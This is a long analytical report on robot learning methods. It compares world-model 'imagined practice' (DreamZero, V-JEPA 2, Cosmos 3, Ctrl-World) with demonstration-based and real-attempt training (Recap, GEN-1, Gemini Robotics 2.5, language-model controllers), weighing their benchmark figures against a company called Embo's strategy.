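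Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong plan in the video, which the robot then carried out accurately. A better video model should therefore improve the robot's performance. In a smaller experiment on easy pick-and-place tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 50% progress and a 5-billion-parameter one averaged 21%. This supports Embo's decision to build a large model, although two sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. Varied data also helped, with 500 hours of it giving 50% progress, compared with 33% for 500 hours of repeated demonstrations.

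The researchers also filmed people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, for 12 minutes in total. Adding this video without action labels raised DreamZero's progress on those tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%, though the gain is uncertain because the standard errors were 8 and 10 percentage points. Twenty minutes of video from another robot gave a similar improvement. Embo would like to get the same effect from internet video, but the researchers filmed exactly the tasks they were going to test.

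DreamZero's memory holds less than seven seconds of video. Ye and colleagues expect it to struggle with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a newer Nvidia model that can act as a world model, an inverse dynamics model or a policy, depending on which parts of the input are missing. Nvidia trained a policy version on DROID's 350 hours. On 30 May it ranked first, and DreamZero third, on RoboArena, where people with suitable robot arms compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which. However, the Cosmos 3 policy had taken part in only 20 comparisons, and its 85-point lead over the runner-up was smaller than the standard deviation of its own score, 122 points. Nvidia's success rates for the policy come from simulators.

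In one of those simulators, earlier training on actions from several kinds of robots, vehicles and people raised the policy's success rate from 28.1% to 36.8%. The two versions of the policy share an architecture and differ in their earlier training, so the additional action data is the better explanation for the gain, though NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* attributes it to the architecture.

### Computing time per action

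The systems compute for very different lengths of time before the robot can move. The second row shows an earlier Cosmos video model, which Assran and colleagues fine-tuned on DROID and used with the same kind of search as V-JEPA 2.

| System | Computing time | Resulting movement | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 16 seconds | One step of up to 13 cm | One RTX 4090, a gaming GPU |
| Earlier Cosmos model | 4 minutes | One step of up to 13 cm | One RTX 4090 |
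| 1X's world model | 12 seconds | 5 seconds of movement | Several GPUs |
| DreamZero | 0.15 seconds | 1.6 seconds of movement | Two GB200 data-centre chips |

A pick-and-place task takes V-JEPA 2 up to 18 steps, or nearly five minutes of computing. The Cosmos model would need 72 minutes, although it tried only a tenth as many actions per step. Cosmos took about 0.3 seconds to evaluate each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 2 milliseconds. Generating full video is impractical for this kind of search, and the Cosmos model never completed a pick-and-place task.

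1X's system is faster because it generates one video instead of comparing hundreds of actions. But 1X's robot, NEO, would still spend about 70% of its time waiting if it had to compute each five-second movement before starting it.

DreamZero originally needed 5.7 seconds per prediction. To speed it up, Ye and colleagues split the work between two chips, reused intermediate results and stored most numbers at lower precision. They also cut the number of denoising steps from 16 to one. To make one step work, they trained a version of the model to predict clean actions from video that was still very noisy. On a table-clearing task, this version averaged 74% progress, compared with 83% for four denoising steps and 52% for one step without that training.

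Because the robot acts in chunks, it doesn't have to pause while DreamZero computes. It receives 30 actions a second, the same rate as Cortex, though the model runs only about seven times a second. Cosmos 3 needs just two workstation GPUs. According to *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), a study of how well such policies follow instructions, Cosmos 3 carries out 32 actions at 15 a second before it receives another observation, so it may take more than two seconds to respond if an object slips.

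A policy trained by imagined practice can avoid most of this computation because it uses the world model during training and can then act without it. Dreamer has such a policy, which chooses actions directly, although Ye and colleagues write that forward models such as Dreamer and V-JEPA 2 need planning or search when the robot acts. V-JEPA 2 does need this, and Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy inside its predictions to speed up the search.

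As published, V-JEPA 2 and 1X's system use prediction to plan. DreamZero uses prediction for pretraining and to guide each set of actions, but it learns those actions by copying teleoperators. None of the three improves through trial and error inside a world model.

### Reinforcement learning inside a video model

The largest gain from imagined practice on a real robot among the 2026 studies here comes from Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*. They fine-tuned a Cosmos 3 policy on 490 demonstrations of four tasks with a UR5 robot arm, then improved it inside Ctrl-World, a separate video model. Each round of practice worked as follows:

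1. Starting from a recorded camera view, the Cosmos 3 policy generated a set of actions and a video of what it expected to happen.
2. Ctrl-World predicted what those actions would actually do, and its last frames became the policy's next observation. The cycle ran five times per attempt.
3. The program compared the two videos pixel by pixel, and compared Ctrl-World's final frame with a photograph of the finished task. Smaller differences earned a higher reward.
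4. The program made 16 attempts from each starting view and trained the policy to favour the actions in the better ones.

For the last step, the program measured each attempt against the others from the same starting view:

advantage = (return − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts to close a laptop had returns of −10, −12, −14 and −16. The average is −13 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the best attempt has an advantage of 1.34 and the worst −1.34. Training makes the best attempt's actions more likely and the worst attempt's less likely. It changed only the part of the policy that generates actions, because the policy could otherwise have increased its reward by generating a less ambitious video that its poor actions could match.

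The table shows the success rates on the real arm before and after this practice. π0.5 is a VLA trained on the same demonstrations.

| Task | Trials per Cosmos 3 policy | Before practice | After practice | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop | 50 | 22.0% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Put the right toy duck in a basket | 60 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Push a T-shaped block into position | 90 | 23.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% |
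| Stack four cups | 30 | 33.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | | 43.4% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

The average gain is 31.7 percentage points. The true gain is probably between 24 and 40 points, a range that accounts only for chance variation in the trials. Imagined practice clearly helped, and it used no further robot time. Successful attempts also became a little faster but were still slow, averaging 41 seconds to close the laptop and nearly three minutes to stack the cups.

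This work is close to Embo's whole plan on a small scale. Both Cosmos 3 and Ctrl-World started from general video training and then learned from robot recordings. The policy then practised inside these world models. Ctrl-World's robot data came from a different kind of arm. But Qiao and colleagues tested the policy on the same four tasks it had learned from demonstrations, and each task needed a photograph of its goal. They did not test whether the improvement carried over to new tasks or new rooms.

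Late in training on the demonstrations, the policy's own videos showed a completed task 50% of the time, but the world model, Ctrl-World, predicted that the policy's actions would complete it only 9% of the time. Since the starting policy succeeded in 43% of real trials, Ctrl-World was probably too pessimistic, or the imagined attempts were too short to finish the longer tasks. The policy could apparently still learn from Ctrl-World's comparisons between attempts. On the laptop task, predicted success peaked after about ten updates and then fell. The researchers suspect that the policy had begun to act in ways Ctrl-World could not predict well, which would limit how long a policy can usefully practise in a world model that isn't updated.

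Other groups found smaller gains, though their robots, tasks and starting policies differed. *WoVR* reports an average improvement of 22.3 points for a π0.5 policy on real robots. In its tests, an earlier method, WMPO, gained 13.4 points on a Franka arm but only 3.4 on a less precise one. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports gains of 23.4 and 13.3 points on two real tasks. Refining the world model and the policy in turn then added another 13.3 points on average. Dreamer's policies also improved when real attempts corrected the model.

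The world model's accuracy limits these gains. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on simulated tasks. On one group of tasks, practice in the least accurate version raised the policy's success rate by 0.8 points, and practice in the other two raised it by 13.8 and 33.4 points. The best version had trained on data from those tasks.

Practising in many varied scenes, as Embo intends, will be harder. *AnyRank* (2026), a study of how to compare robot policies, ran seven policies in 40 varied scenes inside Ctrl-World, the same video model that helped one policy improve at four fixed tasks. The results identified one very weak policy but were otherwise a poor guide to how the policies ranked on real robots.

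## Robots trained without imagined practice

Imagined practice raised the UR5 arm's average success rate from 43% to 75%, but some companies report much higher rates without it. Generalist AI puts the average for its GEN-1 model at 99%, and a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models sorted car parts for Mercedes-Benz with 96% success. These companies rely on large collections of real-world data, simulation and practice on physical robots. Most of their best results come from tasks they had prepared the robot for, whereas Embo wants robots that need no preparation.

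### Learning from real attempts

In *π∗0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) described a VLA that gets better at a task by attempting it on real robots. The company, which also built π0, calls the method Recap. The company first trains the model on demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task while a person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. The company adds both the attempts and the corrections to the training data.

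The corrections cover situations that a smooth demonstration never reaches. With the sticky drawer, the operator would let the robot pull until its fingers began to slip, then take control and wiggle the drawer loose. The recording would begin with the fingers already slipping.

The robot's own attempts are harder to use, because a policy that copied all of them would also copy the mistakes. Recap therefore trains a value function, a network that estimates how well an attempt is going, much like Dreamer's critic. Suppose it estimates the number of seconds left until the task is finished. The advantage of a movement is then the time it saved compared with that estimate:

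advantage = estimate before − (time used + estimate after)

Say a robot is folding a shirt and the estimated time left is 40 seconds. It spends 2 seconds smoothing a sleeve, and the estimate falls to 30. The advantage is 40 − (2 + 30) = +8. If the sleeve bunches up instead and the estimate rises to 45, the advantage is 40 − (2 + 45) = −7.

In a technique called advantage conditioning, the policy trains on both movements, with an extra input that marks the first as better than expected and the second as worse. It learns what good and bad movements look like in the same situation. When the robot is deployed, the program always supplies the "better than expected" mark. According to *Physical AI*, conventional reinforcement learning often needs a great many attempts and can be unstable with large VLAs. Recap collects attempts in batches and updates the policy between them, so developers can test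 each new version on the robot before continuing.

Recap more than doubled throughput (the number of tasks finished per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Most of the throughput gain must have come from speed. If failures fell from 20% to 10%, for example, the robot would finish 90 tasks out of 100 instead of 80, only 12.5% more. To double its throughput, it would also have to work about 1.8 times as fast.

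*Pi∗0.6*, an unsigned set of web notes, gives success rates of 97% for folding T-shirts and about 90% for assembling boxes. It also describes a robot that made espresso from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night. In the conference version of the paper, Amin and colleagues (2026) report hours of folding varied laundry in real homes and reliable box assembly in a factory. Making espresso for 18 hours is more convincing evidence of reliability than a short video, but the robot had practised each of these jobs beforehand.

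Recap and imagined practice both improve a policy by trial and error, but Recap uses real attempts. At three minutes each, a thousand real attempts take 50 hours of robot time, with somebody nearby to help, while a world model can produce a thousand imagined ones without a robot. The advantage of practicing on a real shirt is that the policy can't learn to exploit unrealistic physics, as it could in a world model. Recap can still suffer if its value function misjudges an attempt.

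In April 2025, Physical Intelligence also presented π0.5 as a model with "open-world generalization" that could control a mobile robot and clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had not seen before. The company's clearest figure from 2026 is for new robots rather than new homes. π0.7, from April 2026, learned to pour mostly on a single Franka arm and then poured with a two-armed robot, without demonstrations of two-armed pouring. Such transfers to other robots succeed about 60% of the time, according to a blog post by the vendor Claru. That rate is impressive for a task the robot was not taught, but far too low for handling hot drinks.

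In a testimonial that Physical Intelligence published, a customer that packs orders with robots reports higher success rates and faster work with each generation from π0 to π0.6. The customer still employs a team that steps in remotely when a robot gets stuck. This may be good business, because one person can look after several robots and each intervention could give the model a correction to train on.

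### Half a million hours of physical data

Generalist AI has put more effort into collecting data before the robot starts learning a task. Sacra puts the pretraining data for GEN-1 at over half a million hours of physical interaction, some from robots in homes, warehouses and workplaces, and some from people wearing recording devices during everyday activities. That is about 25 times as much as all public robot data, but the public figure counts only data from robots, so the comparison overstates the difference a little.

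Half a million hours would have been hard for Embo to buy. In the invented budget for Embo's fleet, robots and operators cost $130 an hour, so that many hours would cost $65 million, more than half of the seed round. Generalist probably paid less, because devices worn by people are much cheaper than teleoperated robots.

Generalist claims that more pretraining data makes a robot better at tasks it learns afterwards. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports an experiment in which the company post-trained several versions of GEN-0, its earlier model, on 5.6 hours of recordings for each test. The versions with more pretraining data succeeded more often. Different people had collected the pretraining and post-training data in entirely different environments, so the models could not have memorised the test setting during pretraining. The highest success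 rates, up to 99% in some cases, still needed plenty of recordings of the task itself.

The Robot Report gives the average results for a set of tasks with and without pretraining:

| Model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the tasks | 19% |
| GEN-0, then fine-tuned on the tasks | 64% |
| GEN-1 | 99% |

Embo has not published a comparison like this for Cortex. The increase from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining on physical data helps. The increase from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 may differ from GEN-0 in its design and training as well as its data. Generalist says that GEN-1 works about three times as fast as the previous state of the art, and that each of these results required only an hour of robot data. It also says that GEN-1 has mastered "simple physical tasks" but cannot solve all tasks.

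Some long runs support the high success rate. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied robot arms for the project, reports more than 1,800 block stackings and more than 200 box foldings without human intervention. If the attempts were independent, these runs would put the true intervention rate below about 0.2% for stacking and 1.5% for folding. But the robot repeated the same job at the same station, so a buyer can infer little from these runs about other jobs. Elite Robots also has an interest in a good result.

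The setting was also fairly familiar to the robot. When a customer wants a job automated, Generalist recreates it in its own building with the customer's parts, then adapts the model with about an hour of demonstrations. The finished policy has therefore been trained on the job, although the pretrained model had not. A factory can accept this preparation because the same job may run for years, but few people would buy a household robot that needed it for every chore.

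GEN-1 is more flexible within a task. In one test, the robot was sorting car parts when a washer got bumped and no longer sat properly in its grip. The robot could put the washer down and grasp it again, push it partway into a slot to turn it, or use its other hand. Generalist describes such recoveries as well outside the training data, but with half a million hours of recordings, it's hard to be sure the data included nothing similar.

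### A humanoid on a car production line

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable VLA. DeepMind wants to give robots some of the breadth of its general Gemini models. Rogers explains in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* that the company wants a skill learned in one job, or on one kind of robot, to carry over to the next.

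The system divides the work between two models. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this division in the previous version, released in July. An "embodied reasoning" model plans the task, and the VLA turns each part of the plan into movements. The planner can draw on a large language model's general knowledge without having to produce motor commands many times a second.

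DeepMind tested the new model on more than 200 tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to the earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The figures for individual tasks below come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
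| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

Results can differ a lot between similar tasks, as they do for Cortex's two dishwasher tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that July's version could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the thread first, while a bulb in the socket is already lined up.

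The 96% comes from a trial with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, which makes the Apollo 2 humanoid. According to *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026), the robot worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal parts from randomly filled boxes and put them into trays in the order needed for the cars. The planning model kept track of the sequence, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

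DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials, how long each took or how fast the line was moving, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. It is also unclear whether the 96% applies to single parts or to full trays. If it applies to parts, and a tray holds ten, about a third of the trays would contain at least one mistake:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

Abel notes that a human worker does this job almost without errors. DeepMind calls the trial a proof of concept, which seems fair.

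Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of post-training had greatly improved the model and that its performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real factory line. The small drop is encouraging, since many robot policies fail when the lighting or the table changes. But Mercedes-Benz's boxes and parts may have been familiar to the model, even if the exact workstation was not. Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot* reports that Apptronik also collects training data at Mercedes-Benz, partly by teleoperation, and uses it to train the Gemini Robotics models. Earlier Apollo robots had spent about a year on trial in Kecskemét and Berlin, according to heise online's *Humanoid robots*.

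### Language models as robot controllers

Developers can also have a general language model control a robot without turning the model into a VLA. The model receives camera images, writes a short program that moves the robot, then uses new images to write the next one. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this on a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a head camera.

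Each language model got five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. The researchers then scored it on ten more scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, such as another melody to play on a toy piano. This is a much stricter test of generalization than the factory trial, although both the practice and the scoring took place in a simulator.

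OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: the toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a moving cart, and walking to a goal, which every model did in every episode. On the remaining tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes, or 35%.

The tested models' results on household chores were among their worst. In 90 attempts, the models together put five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Cortex's 93% for putting a bowl in the dishwasher looks very good by comparison, but Embo trained its model for that task and tested it in a familiar room.

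The results on real robots are lower but improving quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, two months earlier. The new model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, a task earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts.

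Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every model designed for robots. Across five benchmarks, the best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the systems are slow.

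Physical skill seems to limit these models more than understanding does. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which four slightly older language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to one such policy, Paimon, at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles. In one set of tests, attempts took 32.5 minutes on average, which is acceptable for research but too slow for practical tasks such as putting away a block.

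Language models also need help with the fast part of the control loop. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly and do much better when they supervise a pretrained controller. A company like Embo could therefore sell the skilled controller while another company's language model does the planning, as in the HomeBody system. Embo would then supply a smaller share of the finished product than if it sold a single model that does everything.

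### Can demonstrations cover enough?

Embo argues that demonstrations "cannot cover every object or situation". That is true, but a policy doesn't need a recording of every drawer if it can learn from some drawers how to open others. How far it can generalize beyond its recordings matters more, as does the cost of adding recordings when it can't.

Robots trained on demonstrations have done more than some experts expected. A roboticist who designed a set of very hard challenges for humanoids told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had wildly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after the company fine-tuned its latest model on more demonstrations.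 So the lack of touch in recordings, though a weakness in principle, has mattered less than one might think, at least once a person has shown the robot the exact task many times.

Corrections weaken Embo's objection further because they only need to cover situations where the current policy fails. As the policy improves, the operators spend their time on increasingly rare problems. But they still have to wait for those problems to occur, and a drawer that jams once in a thousand pulls will produce few corrections.

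A factory can easily collect an hour of robot data for each new task. A plant with 20 jobs would need 20 hours, which one robot could record in a week. But if each of 10,000 homes needed an hour of recordings for each of 30 chores, a company would have to collect 300,000 hours, more than half the size of GEN-1's pretraining set. Demonstrations can work for household robots only if most chores in most homes require no new recordings.

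The table compares how the developers prepared their systems and how much was new in the test.

| System | Result | Preparation | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| π∗0.6 | Roughly half as many failures on some of the hardest tasks | Real attempts and corrections for each task | Varied laundry, some of it in real homes |
| GEN-1 | 99% average success | About an hour of robot data per task | Mainly mishaps during a familiar task |
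| Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz | 96% success | A few weeks of post-training | The move to an active production line |
| π0.7 on another robot body | About 60% success | No demonstrations with the new body for the pouring test | The number of arms |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in simulation | 61% success | Five practice episodes per task | Room, lighting, layout and details of the task |

The systems with the most preparation had the highest figures, and both systems that faced larger changes succeeded about 60% of the time. This is only suggestive because the tasks and robots are so different, but it fits Embo's objection quite well. Demonstrations and corrections can make a robot reliable at a job its developers have chosen, but the evidence that they make it reliable in an unfamiliar kitchen is much weaker.

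That doesn't show that imagined practice is the solution. The UR5 arm that improved inside a video model was also tested on tasks it had already learned, and its final average of 75% is below the figures for GEN-1 and the Mercedes-Benz trial. Embo's argument about demonstrations also does not cover general language models, which have brought the fastest recent progress in varied settings. These models already have broad knowledge from text, images and code, so they need only a little practice with the robot.

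### Video and simulation at Embo's competitors

π∗0.6 and GEN-1 are action models, built to turn what the robot observes into movements. Recap does make a prediction about the future, but its value function only has to estimate how an attempt will turn out. This is far easier than predicting every frame of the attempt, and it leaves the physics to the real world.

Physical Intelligence has nevertheless started to use the kind of data Embo depends on. In December 2025 the company published a study of how VLAs learn robot tasks from video of people, which they become able to do as the models grow. Generalist's wearable devices also record people instead of robots. Both companies can therefore benefit from human experience without first building a world model good enough to practise in.

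Google DeepMind has come closest to Embo's approach. It had already used its Veo video model to rank robot policies, and for Gemini Robotics 2.5 it used Gemini 4 Argon, its general reasoning model. According to 智东西, Argon builds digital copies of real scenes from camera images and generates thousands of varied practice attempts in them, which DeepMind combines with real demonstrations. Argon also analyses video of failed attempts, proposes possible causes, and tests improvements in simulation and on real robots.

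A digital copy of this kind is usually a physics simulation rather than a learned video model, but it serves much the same purpose as imagined practice because the robot can train in many versions of a scene without wearing out hardware. If a general model can now build a simulated kitchen from a few photographs, people no longer have to model every object by hand. Both the general model and Embo's world model would still have to estimate the friction in the drawer, which photographs don't show.

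*Physical AI* recommends learned world models for comparing policies, predicting risks and adding to the training data, but not as a replacement for tests on real robots. DeepMind is well placed to use them in all these ways because it has its own video generators, its earlier work on Dreamer 4 and access to Apptronik's robots. If imagined practice works well on humanoids, DeepMind could add it to Gemini Robotics.
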